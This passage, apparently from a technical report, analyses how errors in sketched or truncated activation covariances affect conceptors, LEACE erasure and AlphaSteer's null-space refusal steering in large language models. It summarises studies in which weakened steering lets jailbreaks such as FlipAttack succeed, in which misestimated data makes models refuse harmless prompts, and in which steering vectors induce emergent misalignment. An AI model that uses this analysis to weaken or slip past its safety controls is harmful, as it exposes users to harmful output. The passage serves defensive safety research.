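The trace is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, so a program can track it exactly with very little memory. But γ is an average, so it can still be far off for a particular direction. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with width 7,168 and k = 64, γ is 23 times too small for the 65th direction and nearly five times too large for the last.

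### Inverting a small matrix instead of a large one

When the matrix is low-rank plus diagonal, the Woodbury identity avoids the d-by-d inverse that LEACE and conceptors need. If V is U with each column multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, then

(D + VVᵀ)⁻¹ = D⁻¹ − D⁻¹V(I + VᵀD⁻¹V)⁻¹VᵀD⁻¹

Inverting D only requires dividing by its diagonal entries. The matrix in the middle, which also has to be inverted, is k-by-k. With k = 64, it is 112 times narrower than the original matrix.

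With a ridge γI in place of D, the middle matrix is diagonal too, and the formula becomes

(UΛUᵀ + γI)⁻¹ = (1/γ)(I − U diag(λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)) Uᵀ)

The program finds LEACE's vector u by multiplying this by the difference in means r. That takes about 2 million operations, compared with 123 billion for solving the full system.

A conceptor is just as simple to compute from a sketch. Let the sketch of the second-moment matrix have directions U and eigenvalues λᵢ. With the usual factors sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + c), the conceptor is

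Ĉ = U diag(sᵢ) Uᵀ

This version deletes everything outside the kept directions. If those directions have average energy γ, they should instead keep the fraction f = γ/(γ + c), which gives

Ĉh = fh + U diag(sᵢ − f) Uᵀh

In the two-dimensional example with c = 4, the sketch keeps the first diagonal, with eigenvalue 16 and factor 0.8. The trace is 20, so γ is 4 and f is 0.5. The activation (4, 2) becomes 0.5 × (4, 2) + 0.3 × (3, 3) = (2.9, 1.9), which is exact because the sketch drops only one direction. The version without γ gave (2.4, 2.4).

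Frangella and colleagues are sceptical about solving linear systems directly from a sketch. They measure a problem's size by its effective dimension, the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) over all d directions, which has the same form as the sum of a conceptor's factors. To guarantee a relative error of 26ε in the solution, the number of random vectors must be about three times the effective dimension calculated with εγ in place of γ. If γ is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue and the allowed error is 26%, a problem of width 7,168 requires 201 random vectors when each eigenvalue is 0.9 times the one before, but about 6,300 when the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

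They recommend using the sketch to speed up conjugate gradients, which solves the original system by repeatedly multiplying by the exact matrix. On a problem with 10,000 coordinates, conjugate gradients with a rank-800 sketch reached machine precision in 13 steps, while ordinary conjugate gradients stalled. This seems the better option for LEACE at width 7,168, since the exact covariance fits on one GPU and the solution is needed only once per concept.

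### The savings at width 7,168

To apply a rank-64 matrix, the GPU computes the 64 numbers Uᵀh, rescales them and multiplies by U. This takes 4dk operations instead of 2d², which is d/(2k) = 56 times fewer. A symmetric matrix such as a conceptor uses the same U for both multiplications, so its storage falls by a factor of 112.

| | Full matrix | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers stored | 51 million | 459,000 |
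| Operations per token | 103 million | 1.8 million |
| Added arithmetic, every layer of Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 0.08% |
| Added arithmetic, full state at every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 102% | 0.5% |
| 64 concepts at every layer of Kimi K3, in BF16 | 612 GB | 5.5 GB |

The full-state row assumes four streams, as before. Low-rank factorisation matters most in the last two rows, where full matrices were impractical. For a single matrix at one layer, most of the delay came from the hook, so doing 56 times fewer operations would barely change the speed.

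### Activation covariances in model compression

Engineers already use activation covariances to compress language models. Zhou, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, convert attention layers so that the model stores less for each earlier token. This requires replacing each key or value weight matrix W with a low-rank matrix Ŵ. An ordinary SVD makes Ŵ as close as possible to W. CARE instead minimises the average change in the layer's output, which equals

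‖R^(1/2)(W − Ŵ)‖²

where R is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs. The program takes the SVD of R^(1/2)W, keeps the largest singular values and multiplies by the inverse of R^(1/2).

Zhou and colleagues use 256 text samples of 32 tokens by default, which gives 8,192 activations. For Llama-3.1-8B that is two per coordinate, far fewer than needed to estimate the small eigenvalues accurately. They also mix in a small multiple of the identity. Varying its weight from 0.001 to 0.1 changed average accuracy by less than three points. They attribute this small effect to the method's reliance on the leading directions.

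The table shows perplexity on WikiText without retraining, where lower is better. CARE uses the same rank in every layer here, and its covariance comes from Alpaca's general instructions.

| Model | Rank | Original | Ordinary SVD | CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 7.2 | 537.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 512 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 10.0 | 2,562 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 512 | 10.0 | 34.0 | 12.0 |
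| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | – | 6,194 | 10.0 |

SVD-LLM V2, an earlier method that also whitens the activations, performed about as well as CARE. Its perplexity on Llama at rank 256 was 47.3. The improvement over ordinary SVD therefore seems to come from using activation statistics, not from a detail of CARE.

The score tables cover models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues also claim gains on Llama-3.1-70B in the abstract, and they used that model's covariances to decide each layer's rank. Llama-3.1-70B is 8,192 wide, so people already estimate covariance matrices at the width of the largest open models. However, CARE changes weights once and does not steer a running model, so it is evidence more about estimation than about control.

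What compression preserves depends on the text used to compute the covariance. For Llama at rank 256, computing the covariance from WikiText instead of Alpaca reduced WikiText perplexity from 48.4 to 16.1. In a separate test, the MMLU score was 55.3% with a covariance computed from MMLU questions and 37.7% with one computed from WikiText.

Even with suitable text, the objective is an average over tokens, so rare features have little effect on it. Suppose a dangerous request produces a component of 10 along some direction on one token in 10,000, and zero on all others. Its average energy is 10²/10,000 = 0.01. An ordinary feature with a component of 1 on every token has an average energy of 1, so a low-rank approximation of the activations keeps the ordinary feature first. Dropping the rare feature adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, but it removes the whole component on the token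 with the dangerous request. A user who already knows that direction can add it to U as an extra column, which takes only 7,168 more numbers per layer.

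## How does an error in the covariance change the intervention?

A conceptor changes roughly in proportion to an error in the covariance, while a hard projector can project onto a completely different subspace if the eigenvalues on either side of its cutoff are close. LEACE still erases the concept with almost any substitute for the covariance, although it changes the activations more than necessary. The exception is a truncated covariance, which can leave most of the concept in place.

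Below, ε is the spectral norm of the difference between the estimated matrix and the true one. It includes sampling, compression and numerical error.

### Conceptors change gradually

A conceptor built from the second-moment matrix R scales each eigenvector's direction by λ/(λ + c). As a matrix formula, this is

C = R(R + cI)⁻¹ = I − c(R + cI)⁻¹

The literature usually writes c as 1/α², where α is the aperture. Let R̂ be the estimate of R and Ĉ the conceptor built from it. Subtracting the two conceptors gives

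Ĉ − C = c(R + cI)⁻¹(R̂ − R)(R̂ + cI)⁻¹

No eigenvalue of R + cI or R̂ + cI is below c, so each inverse has a spectral norm of at most 1/c. The conceptor therefore changes by at most

c · (1/c) · ε · (1/c) = ε/c = α²ε

The eigengap does not appear in this bound. Two directions with nearly equal energy have nearly equal factors, so mixing them up in the estimate hardly changes the intervention.

Frangella and colleagues proved a sharper bound for regularised inverses. Translated to conceptors, it limits the change to

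ε / (ε + c)

The existing proof covers estimates that never overstate the energy in any direction, but the bound holds for errors of either sign. R̂ is at most R + εI in every direction, and raising the energy in every direction never lowers the conceptor, so the conceptor of R̂ is at most that of R + εI. Adding ε to an eigenvalue λ of R raises its factor in the conceptor by at most ε/(ε + c), with equality when λ is zero. Swapping R and R̂ gives the other half of the bound.

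In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are 16 and 4, and c is 4. Dropping the smaller eigenvalue introduces an error of 4 in the covariance, so the bound on the change in the intervention is 4/8 = 0.5. The actual change is also 0.5, because the factor for that eigenvalue's direction falls from 0.5 to 0.

An error in the covariance changes the intervention much more in weak directions than in strong ones. With c = 4, overstating the energy by 1 raises the factor by 0.01 where the true energy is 16, by 0.06 where it is 4, and by 0.2 where it is zero.

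The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with c. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and c is 1% of the largest. A 1,024-row Frequent Directions sketch has an error of at most 0.43% of the largest eigenvalue, so the conceptor changes by at most 0.30. With 256 rows, the bound rises to 0.71, so the sketch could delete a direction that the exact conceptor would mostly keep.

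A large aperture makes this worse. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used an aperture of 10, so c was 0.01. Nearly all their nonzero eigenvalues were far above 0.01, so their conceptors were almost hard projectors onto the directions in the sample.

To suppress a concept, a user applies I − C. The error is the same size as before, but a direction missing from C now passes through unchanged instead of being removed. Frequent Directions and the Nyström approximation never overstate the energy in any direction, so a suppressor built from either may be too weak in some directions but is never too strong. In the example, I − C should halve the component along (1, −1), but the truncated version leaves all of it.

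### Hard projectors can turn abruptly

A hard projector multiplies each direction by 1 or 0, so a tiny change in the ranking of two eigenvalues can switch a direction from kept to deleted. The Davis–Kahan theorem, published in 1970, limits how far the kept subspace can rotate. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the true and estimated subspaces, meaning the largest angle between a vector in one and the closest vector in the other. If both projectors keep k directions, then

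sin θ ≤ 2ε / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The denominator is the eigengap. The sine of the angle, sin θ, is also the spectral norm of the difference between the two projectors. In the original Davis–Kahan theorem, the gap is between true eigenvalues and estimated ones. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves a version that uses only the true eigenvalues. The form above, for the largest angle, appears in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025).

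Suppose an error adds 0.1 to the covariance entries that link two eigenvectors. If their eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the leading eigenvector turns by about 0.5 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 16 and 15.9, the same error turns it by 32 degrees. A conceptor with c = 4 has factors of 0.800 and 0.799 for the second pair, and the error changes the conceptor by only about 0.001.

Once the error exceeds half the gap, the theorem gives no limit on the angle between the estimated and true leading directions, and an example from Yu and colleagues shows that none is possible. In the example, the true variances along two axes are 3 and 1, and their estimates are slightly below 2 and exactly 2. The gap is 2 and the error is just over 1, but the estimated leading direction is at a right angle to the true one.

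Small gaps are common when eigenvalues fall slowly. With eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gap between the 64th and 65th is 0.024% of the largest eigenvalue. The theorem gives a guarantee only if ε is below 0.012%, but 100,000 independent activations give an error of about 1%.

That comparison overstates the effect of sampling error, which is smaller along weak directions. For Gaussian data, the noise in the covariance entry for two directions is proportional to the square root of the product of their eigenvalues. With 100,000 activations, this noise typically rotates the 64th and 65th directions by about 11 degrees within the plane they span. The 64-dimensional subspace can rotate further, because many other directions have similar eigenvalues.

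A rotation across a small gap barely affects how much energy the projector keeps. Replacing a direction of energy 16 with one of energy 15.9 loses only 0.1. But one of those directions might carry a signal for refusal while the other carries punctuation, and the covariance doesn't measure their importance. A user can reduce the risk by placing the cutoff at a large gap, if there is one, or by using factors that fall gradually.

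### LEACE still erases with the wrong covariance

In the two-class form of LEACE, let r be the difference between the class means. Any vector u with a nonzero uᵀr erases the concept. If a program solves for u using a positive-definite matrix G (one that assigns positive variance to every direction) in place of the covariance S, then u = G⁻¹r, and uᵀr = rᵀG⁻¹r is always positive. The edit therefore meets the erasure condition in *LEACE* however wrong G is, provided r is exact. The same argument works for more than two classes.

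A wrong G only increases the distortion, meaning the mean squared change to the activations. For each direction, take the ratio of the true variance to the variance that G assigns. Let κ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices and their inverses, shows that the distortion is at most

(κ + 1)² / (4κ)

times the minimum. If G is within 10% of the true variance in every direction, this is an increase of at most 1%. If it is wrong by up to a factor of two either way, κ can be 4 and the increase is at most 56%. Multiplying G by a constant has no effect.

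A sketch plus a ridge is positive-definite, so it keeps the guarantee of erasure. *Robust, randomized preconditioning for kernel ridge regression* (2023) bounds κ for a Nyström approximation with μI added. Compared with the exact matrix plus the same μI, κ is at most 1 plus the trace of the approximation error divided by μ. The proof uses only the fact that the approximation never overstates the variance, so it also covers Frequent Directions. Replacing the trace with the spectral norm gives a tighter limit:

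κ ≤ 1 + ε/μ

Choosing μ = ε makes κ at most 2 and the increase at most 12.5%. The increase is relative to the exact ridge solution, with the ridge counted as extra variance.

A less robust option is to approximate the inverse by keeping only its strongest directions, which are those with the least variance. *Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Inverse Approximations under Noise* (2025) proves a bound for this method, but only if neither the smallest eigenvalue nor the eigengap at the cutoff is less than 4ε. With 64 directions kept at width 7,168 and eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this condition would require an error below about five billionths of the largest eigenvalue, which is smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

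In practice r is also an estimate. If it is wrong by a vector e, the edit removes the measured difference and leaves some of the true one. The leftover can be as long as

‖e‖ / cos φ

where φ is the angle between u and the measured r. An orthogonal projection has φ = 0 and doesn't magnify e. In the four-point LEACE example, φ is 45 degrees, so the edit can magnify e by a factor of 1.41. A poor covariance estimate can make φ larger, and then covariance error does weaken erasure indirectly.

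The same factor explains a failure in the concept-scrubbing experiments. At certain layers of some models, repeated LEACE edits made the activations grow until the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. SAL, which projects orthogonally, never caused this. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending the two edits whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The blend still erases the concept, because both matrices send C to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

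Errors in the covariance estimates also affect only part of what covariance matching does. The means still align, because the map's constant term aligns them whatever matrix the map uses, but the matched variances can be wrong. If the source and target estimates are both within 10% of the true variance in every direction, the matched variances will be between 18% too small and 22% too large.

### Truncation leaves part of the concept behind

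A truncated covariance is not positive-definite, so LEACE's whiten, project and unwhiten steps use a pseudo-inverse and ignore the dropped directions. Let the columns of U be the directions kept. The edit sends the mean difference to

(I − UUᵀ)r

This is exactly the part of the concept outside the retained subspace, and the edit does not touch it.

Consider two equally common Gaussian classes in two dimensions. Within each class, the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the class means differ by (1, 1). A linear classifier can combine the two coordinates, and its best accuracy depends on the squared separation

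1²/100 + 1²/1 = 1.01

Half the square root of this is 0.502, so the classifier's accuracy is 69.2%, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.502.

Keeping only the first direction preserves 100/101, or 99%, of the within-class variance. The truncated edit replaces the first coordinate with a constant and leaves the second, which carries nearly all the evidence about the class, unchanged. The means now differ by (0, 1), so the squared separation is 1 and the best accuracy is still 69.1%.

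Adding a diagonal term fixes this. The omitted variance averages 1, so the dropped direction gets γ = 1, which restores the exact covariance in this example. The table compares several edits.

| Edit | Mean difference left | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | 69.2% | 0 |
| Exact LEACE | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.5 |
| First direction only | (0, 1) | 69.1% | 100.3 |
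| First direction plus γ = 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.5 |
| First direction plus γ = 10 | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.8 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0) | 50% | 51 |

Even a γ ten times too large erases the concept completely and raises the distortion by only about 50%. The orthogonal projection needs no covariance and erases the concept just as well, but it changes the activations about 20 times as much as LEACE does.

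The two-vector form of LEACE behaves differently under truncation. If a program computes u from the truncated covariance but still subtracts multiples of the full r, it erases the concept in the example, but with a mean squared change of 200.5, about 80 times the minimum. Formulas that agree exactly for the true covariance can therefore fail in different ways when it is truncated. With more than two classes, even the full-r version can leave part of the concept if truncation hides some of the differences between class means.

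The example generalizes to any number of Gaussian coordinates. The squared separation is a sum over eigenvectors, where each term is the squared mean difference along the eigenvector divided by the variance along it. Truncation removes the terms with the largest variances, which contribute least for a mean difference of a given size. The share of variance retained is therefore a poor measure of how well the edit will erase.

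The choice of data matters in real models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much of the mean difference for sentiment lay in the ten leading directions of Gemma's activations. They found at least 95% of its squared length there when they pooled positive and negative sentences, but about 10% when they used only one kind. The gap was smaller on Qwen and for political leaning.

The same subspaces would be risky for a truncated version of LEACE, though they were not testing LEACE. For one kind of sentence, about 90% of the squared difference would remain after the edit. Even if the subspace captured 95% of the squared difference, the remaining difference could be 22% as long as the original, and a classifier could exploit it if the variance in that direction were small.

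### How benign prompts leak through a null space

AlphaSteer adds the refusal vector r in proportion to a score wᵀh, where w lies in the directions that the method treats as unused by benign prompts. If the benign second-moment matrix R has eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ, the mean squared score on benign prompts is

wᵀRw = Σ λⱼ(wᵀvⱼ)²

Each benign direction leaks its energy multiplied by its squared overlap with w. An exact null space would make every term zero. With an estimate, let τ be the largest estimated eigenvalue that the method treats as zero. Then

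wᵀRw ≤ ‖w‖²(τ + ε)

This bound doesn't require an eigengap either. A small gap lets the null space rotate, but it rotates towards directions with about the same energy, so the average leakage hardly changes. Rotation is dangerous when it is towards strong benign directions. In the earlier example with benign eigenvalues of 16 and 0.25, tilting w by 5 degrees towards the stronger direction would raise the mean squared score by 48%.

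Störk derived the same dependence for continual learning, where training should avoid the directions that an earlier task uses. If the estimated directions are off by a small angle, random noise in training causes forgetting in proportion to the squared sine of that angle. When the method runs out of space and drops a protected direction, that direction's eigenvalue limits the resulting harm.

Sheng and colleagues measured how much energy leaks into the null space of Llama-3.1-8B. Their coverage score is the share of a benign activation's energy (its squared length) that lies inside the protected subspace. The rest leaks into the null space, where w can act on it. When the benign data did not include maths problems, average coverage on maths prompts was 0.92 instead of 0.97. The leaked share therefore rose from 3% to 8%, but the model's maths accuracy did not fall. This may be because coverage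 counts all the energy outside the protected subspace, whereas only the component along w produces a push.

The bound limits an average, so it only weakly constrains the push on an individual prompt. A rare kind of benign request could receive a large push each time it appears while contributing almost nothing to wᵀRw. A covariance estimate that misses benign directions therefore tends to cause unnecessary refusals. Protecting too many directions can instead make the model comply with harmful prompts, because the projector removes any part of the harmful signal that lies along those directions.

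Sketches also save less memory for null-space methods than for conceptors. AlphaSteer protects 40% of the directions, which would be 2,867 at width 7,168. A Frequent Directions sketch can't represent more directions than it has rows, so it would need at least 2,867 rows. The fast version keeps twice as many rows while running, so it would store about 41 million numbers, compared with 51 million for the exact matrix.

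### Why rare inputs matter

All these bounds measure energy, so they give little protection to a direction that a model uses strongly but rarely.

In the simplest form of the guarantee by Ghashami and colleagues (k = 0), a Frequent Directions sketch with l rows understates the energy in any direction by at most the total energy divided by l. With 256 rows, the limit is 1/256 of the total, or about 0.4%. A direction with more energy than this must appear in the sketch, but one with less may be missing entirely. Similarly, when the counting algorithm behind Frequent Directions has 256 counters, only items that make up more than 1/256 of the stream are sure to keep one.

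Suppose all activations have the same length, and a dangerous kind of request puts 10% of its squared length along one direction that nothing else uses. The simple guarantee ensures that 256 rows keep this direction only if such requests supply at least about 4% of the tokens. If they supply one token in 10,000, the direction holds 0.001% of the total squared length, and the guarantee requires 100,000 rows, more than the 7,168 in the exact matrix.

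The tail form of the guarantee often gives a lower limit. If the 100 strongest directions hold 95% of the total energy, the limit for 256 rows falls to 5%/(256 − 100), or 0.032% of the total. Massive activations weaken this form less, because the tail excludes the few directions they dominate. But 0.032% is still 32 times the energy of the rare direction.

These limits are the most a sketch can lose, and a particular sketch may lose less. But if the running total of subtracted energy exceeds the energy of a direction the user cares about, the sketch isn't guaranteed to have kept that direction.

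More rows do not help if the data never included a rare kind of input. If one benign prompt in 10,000 uses a particular direction, a random sample of 14,000 prompts has about a one in four chance of containing none of them. The direction would then appear unused even in a covariance computed exactly from that sample.

To address either problem, the user has to decide in advance which inputs matter. The user can collect rare inputs and build a separate sketch from them, so that common text does not take up the rows they need. One stored vector is enough for a direction the user already knows. Neither remedy helps with an unanticipated danger.

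### Guarantees and remedies

| Intervention | Approximation | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptor | Any estimate with error ε | Changes by at most ε/(ε + c) | Accuracy in weak directions when ε is near or above c | Smaller aperture, or a nonzero factor for dropped directions |
| Suppression with I − C | Frequent Directions or Nyström | Never suppresses too much | Suppression of missed directions | Add known concept directions |
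| Hard projector | Any estimate with error ε | Limited rotation if ε is below half the eigengap | Any limit on rotation if ε is larger | Cut at a large gap, or use gradual factors |
| LEACE | Positive-definite substitute | Erasure of the measured mean difference | Smallest possible change | More data, or a well-chosen ridge |
| LEACE | Truncated covariance with pseudo-inverse | Erasure inside the retained subspace | Erasure outside it | Add a diagonal |
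| Covariance matching | Full-rank estimates | Matching means | Exactly matching spread | More data for both classes |
| Null-space steering | Estimated benign second-moment matrix | Average leakage of at most ‖w‖²(τ + ε) | Zero push on every benign prompt | More varied benign data, and enough rows |
| Any of these | 256-row Frequent Directions sketch | Directions above 0.4% of total energy survive | Rare directions may vanish | Separate sketches, or stored directions |

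## Does lost accuracy weaken safety control in experiments?

Lost accuracy can weaken safety control, but in the few experiments that vary accuracy and measure behaviour, ordinary answers usually get worse first. For example, when AlphaSteer had too little benign data, the model refused slightly more harmful prompts and far more harmless ones. If an operator then turned the steering down to fix this, some attacks would start to work again. Most published safety tests on larger models use steering along a single direction, so they provide little evidence about errors in a full matrix.

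### Moving AlphaSteer's cutoff

AlphaSteer treats the smallest eigenvalues of the benign second-moment matrix as zero and protects the directions with larger eigenvalues from steering. Sheng and colleagues varied the share of eigenvalues treated as zero on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. A larger share leaves fewer protected directions, so the experiment also shows how far a user can reduce the matrix's rank.

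| Eigenvalues treated as zero | Directions protected | Average defence rate | Lowest rate for any attack | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3,686 | 81.8 | 54 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 92.4 | 70 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 1,638 | 91.9 | 63 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 410 | 97.9 | 90 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 41 | 98.8 | 93 | 42.1 |

Protecting too many directions weakened the defence, probably because the projector removed part of the harmful signal along with the benign one. With 3,686 protected directions, the model refused 63% of the ReNeLLM jailbreaks, compared with 100% at the usual cutoff. Protecting too few damaged ordinary answers, and with only 41 protected directions, accuracy on the easier maths set fell from 81% without steering to 33%.

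The row with 410 directions is the most interesting for large models. This setting lowered utility by about four points but raised the lowest defence rate from 63% to 90%. At a width of 7,168, the same share would be 717 directions, which need a much smaller sketch than the 2,867 required at the usual cutoff. However, Sheng and colleagues computed the eigenvectors exactly, and a sketch would add errors. It is also unclear whether the number of directions worth protecting grows with width.

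### Cutting the benign data

A second test kept the cutoff at 60% and reduced the number of benign prompts from about 14,000 to 3,000 and then 1,000. The model went from answering 91% of XSTest's safe but alarming-looking questions to 58% and then 48%. Accuracy on the easier maths set fell from 84% to 78% and then 46%.

Refusal of harmful prompts did not fall. With 1,000 benign prompts, the average defence rate was 99.7%, the highest of the three. (For 3,000 prompts, the printed average is 98.7%, but the seven separate rates average only 92.1%. Six of the seven are identical to those for 14,000 prompts, so they may be a copying error.)

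Results on harmless prompts worsened because the sample had low rank. With 1,000 activations, at least 3,096 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero, so AlphaSteer's choice of unused directions is partly arbitrary. Sheng and colleagues confirmed that the protected subspace covered less of the benign test activations when the sample was smaller.

An operator who measured only refusals would conclude that the smallest sample worked best. Measuring ordinary answers as well would probably lead the operator to lower the strength λ, and with FlipAttack a small reduction removed almost all protection. An error that first appears as needless refusals can therefore lead an operator to weaken the defence.

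This may also have happened in the toxicity comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, where AlphaSteer could have needed a weaker edit to stay within the limit on damage to ordinary text.

### From 1 billion to 8 billion parameters

Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of model size on only two more models, Llama versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. AlphaSteer raised the average defence rate from 58.3% to 97.6% on the smaller model and from 62.9% to 94.1% on the larger one. Utility fell by less than two points on each.

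Results for the Cipher attack varied more across models. With AlphaSteer, the 1-billion-parameter model refused 97% of these prompts, the 3-billion model 76%, and the 8-billion model from the main experiment 63%. Three models from two releases are too few to establish a trend, but most of this difference disappears in the averages. All three are also far smaller than the models that would need a sketch.

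### Filtering a steering vector through a few dimensions

Approximation can also improve steering if it discards the right directions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses a low-dimensional projection to remove unwanted directions from a steering vector. If the training texts for a concept are mostly about one topic, the difference in means contains the topic as well as the concept, and steering pushes the model towards both.

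Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs examples of several concepts. It first averages the mean activations of all the concept classes to get a common centre μ. For each class c, it computes

S_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

over that class's activations. For the target concept t, it then forms

A = S_t − β × (average of S_c over the other classes)

where β sets how strongly to penalise directions that the other classes use. The k leading eigenvectors of A span the subspace to keep. If P is the orthogonal projector onto it, and μ_t is the target's mean, the steering vector is

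v = P(μ_t − μ)

For example, suppose the target's activations have energy 20 along a topic direction and 8 along a concept direction, while the other classes average 21 and 1. Keeping the direction of greatest energy would keep the topic direction. With β = 1, the eigenvalues of A are −1 for the topic and 7 for the concept, so CCS keeps the concept direction. If μ_t − μ is (3, 2) in these coordinates, the steering vector becomes (0, 2).

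Xenos and colleagues tested this idea by planting a topic in the training data for ten concepts from AxBench. They grouped the training instructions into five topics and built two sets of equal size, one with the natural mix and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Without the projection, the planted topic cut the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. With the projection, the score was 0.543, 12% below CCS on the balanced set. Removing the topic direction by hand, using the topic labels, gave 0.583. The projection reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the planted direction from 0.849 to 0.071.

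The main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. With both settings tuned, CCS beat six other activation steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. The table shows the results for Gemma. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. AxBench is scored from 0 to 2, and the other two columns from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
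| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS, k = 32 and β = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, k = 32, β tuned | 90.2 | 0.82 | 80.7 | 89.2 |
| CCS, both tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Choosing the number of dimensions separately for each concept added little to a fixed 32. On AxBench, choosing β mattered much more. Across all three models, CCS with 32 dimensions still beat every other activation method in 11 of the 12 combinations with a tuned β, and in 10 with β fixed at 1.

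Cross-validation often chose very few dimensions. On Llama, it chose one dimension for 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts and 32 dimensions for only four. Keeping every dimension is the same as not projecting, which lowered the AxBench score by 0.17 to 0.19. Feng, Li and colleagues similarly found in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) that changing at most 100 selected coordinates beat changing whole blocks of activations on reasoning, maths and text-generation tasks.

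These results are encouraging for low-rank methods, but they are mostly not about safety. None of the four benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. AxBench measures whether the model brings concepts such as fishing or dog training into its responses, and two of the other benchmarks cover personality traits and emotions. TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test, but its score also depends on informativeness. In one example, the unsteered Qwen model answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative.

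CCS also ends by adding one fixed direction, so the experiment doesn't test a matrix in the running model. The matrices are used only to build the vector. Sketching them could make a topic direction look specific to the target if the sketch understates how much energy the other classes have along that direction. Xenos and colleagues warn that estimates of S_c can be unreliable with very few examples, but they did not vary the number of examples or compress the matrices.

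### How much of a harmful behaviour do a few directions carry?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can produce the same effect without changing the weights. They ran the original model and a copy trained on insecure code on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They then added these averages to the original model's activations as steering vectors.

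To find out how many directions the effect needs, they projected the vectors onto k dimensions and rescaled them to their original length. They tested Qwen3.5-27B (width 5,120) on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table shows how often the model gave a coherent, harmful answer.

| Dimensions kept | Coherent harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% |
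| 5 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 13.1% |
| Full vector | 33.6% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace because the rate levels off at ten dimensions, but it levels off far below the rate for the full vector. In their main results, the full vector's rate is 23.3% with the same layers and strength, so ten dimensions reproduced between 40% and 58% of the effect, depending on which figure is used. A large part of the behaviour therefore depended on something outside those ten dimensions.

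Someone who tested only the one-dimensional version would have found no harmful answers in 313 attempts and might have declared the vector safe. A filter that removed only the ten leading directions might also leave enough of the vector to cause harm, but this is an inference from Cao and colleagues' results, since they did not test removal.

The right rank may also depend on the prompt. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) extended both addition and ablation from single vectors to subspaces and found that refusal has no universal geometry, since its structure can differ substantially with the context in which the model refuses. A rank that works for plainly worded requests could therefore be too low for other kinds of requests.

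*Refusal Steering* (2025) also argues that refusal is spread over many dimensions, but its evidence is weaker. It sorted the coordinates of a steering vector for Qwen3-Next-80B by size and found that they shrank gradually, with no sharp drop after the first few. But a single direction can have thousands of nonzero coordinates, and rotating the space could leave it with only one. The result shows that refusal doesn't line up with a few coordinates, but it doesn't show how many directions refusal needs.

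### When the model itself loses precision

Operators often store a large model's weights at 4 bits each to save memory. This quantisation rounds every weight, so it changes the activations even if the intervention matrix stays exact.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared quantised models with controls whose weights contained matched errors. Behaviour depended on the particular rounding error. In Qwen2.5-3B, with the start of the reply fixed, quantisation lowered the activation's component along the refusal direction by 0.80, while a mirror-image error raised it by 0.13. An error bound based only on size would treat these two cases alike.

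The change along the refusal direction did not reliably predict behaviour, though. In Qwen, the versions with the largest drops did not comply most, and in Llama-3.2-3B larger drops were only weakly associated with more compliance. In both models, the component along this direction also changed in settings where behaviour stayed the same. An engineer who checks only this component could therefore raise false alarms or miss a change in behaviour that has another cause.

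The same steering strength may have a different effect once a model is quantised. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength until each model shows the same change in behaviour, then compares the side effects. It covers several models and quantisation schemes, all of which round only the weights. Steering reasoning length failed asymmetrically, so a test in one direction may not reveal a problem in the other.

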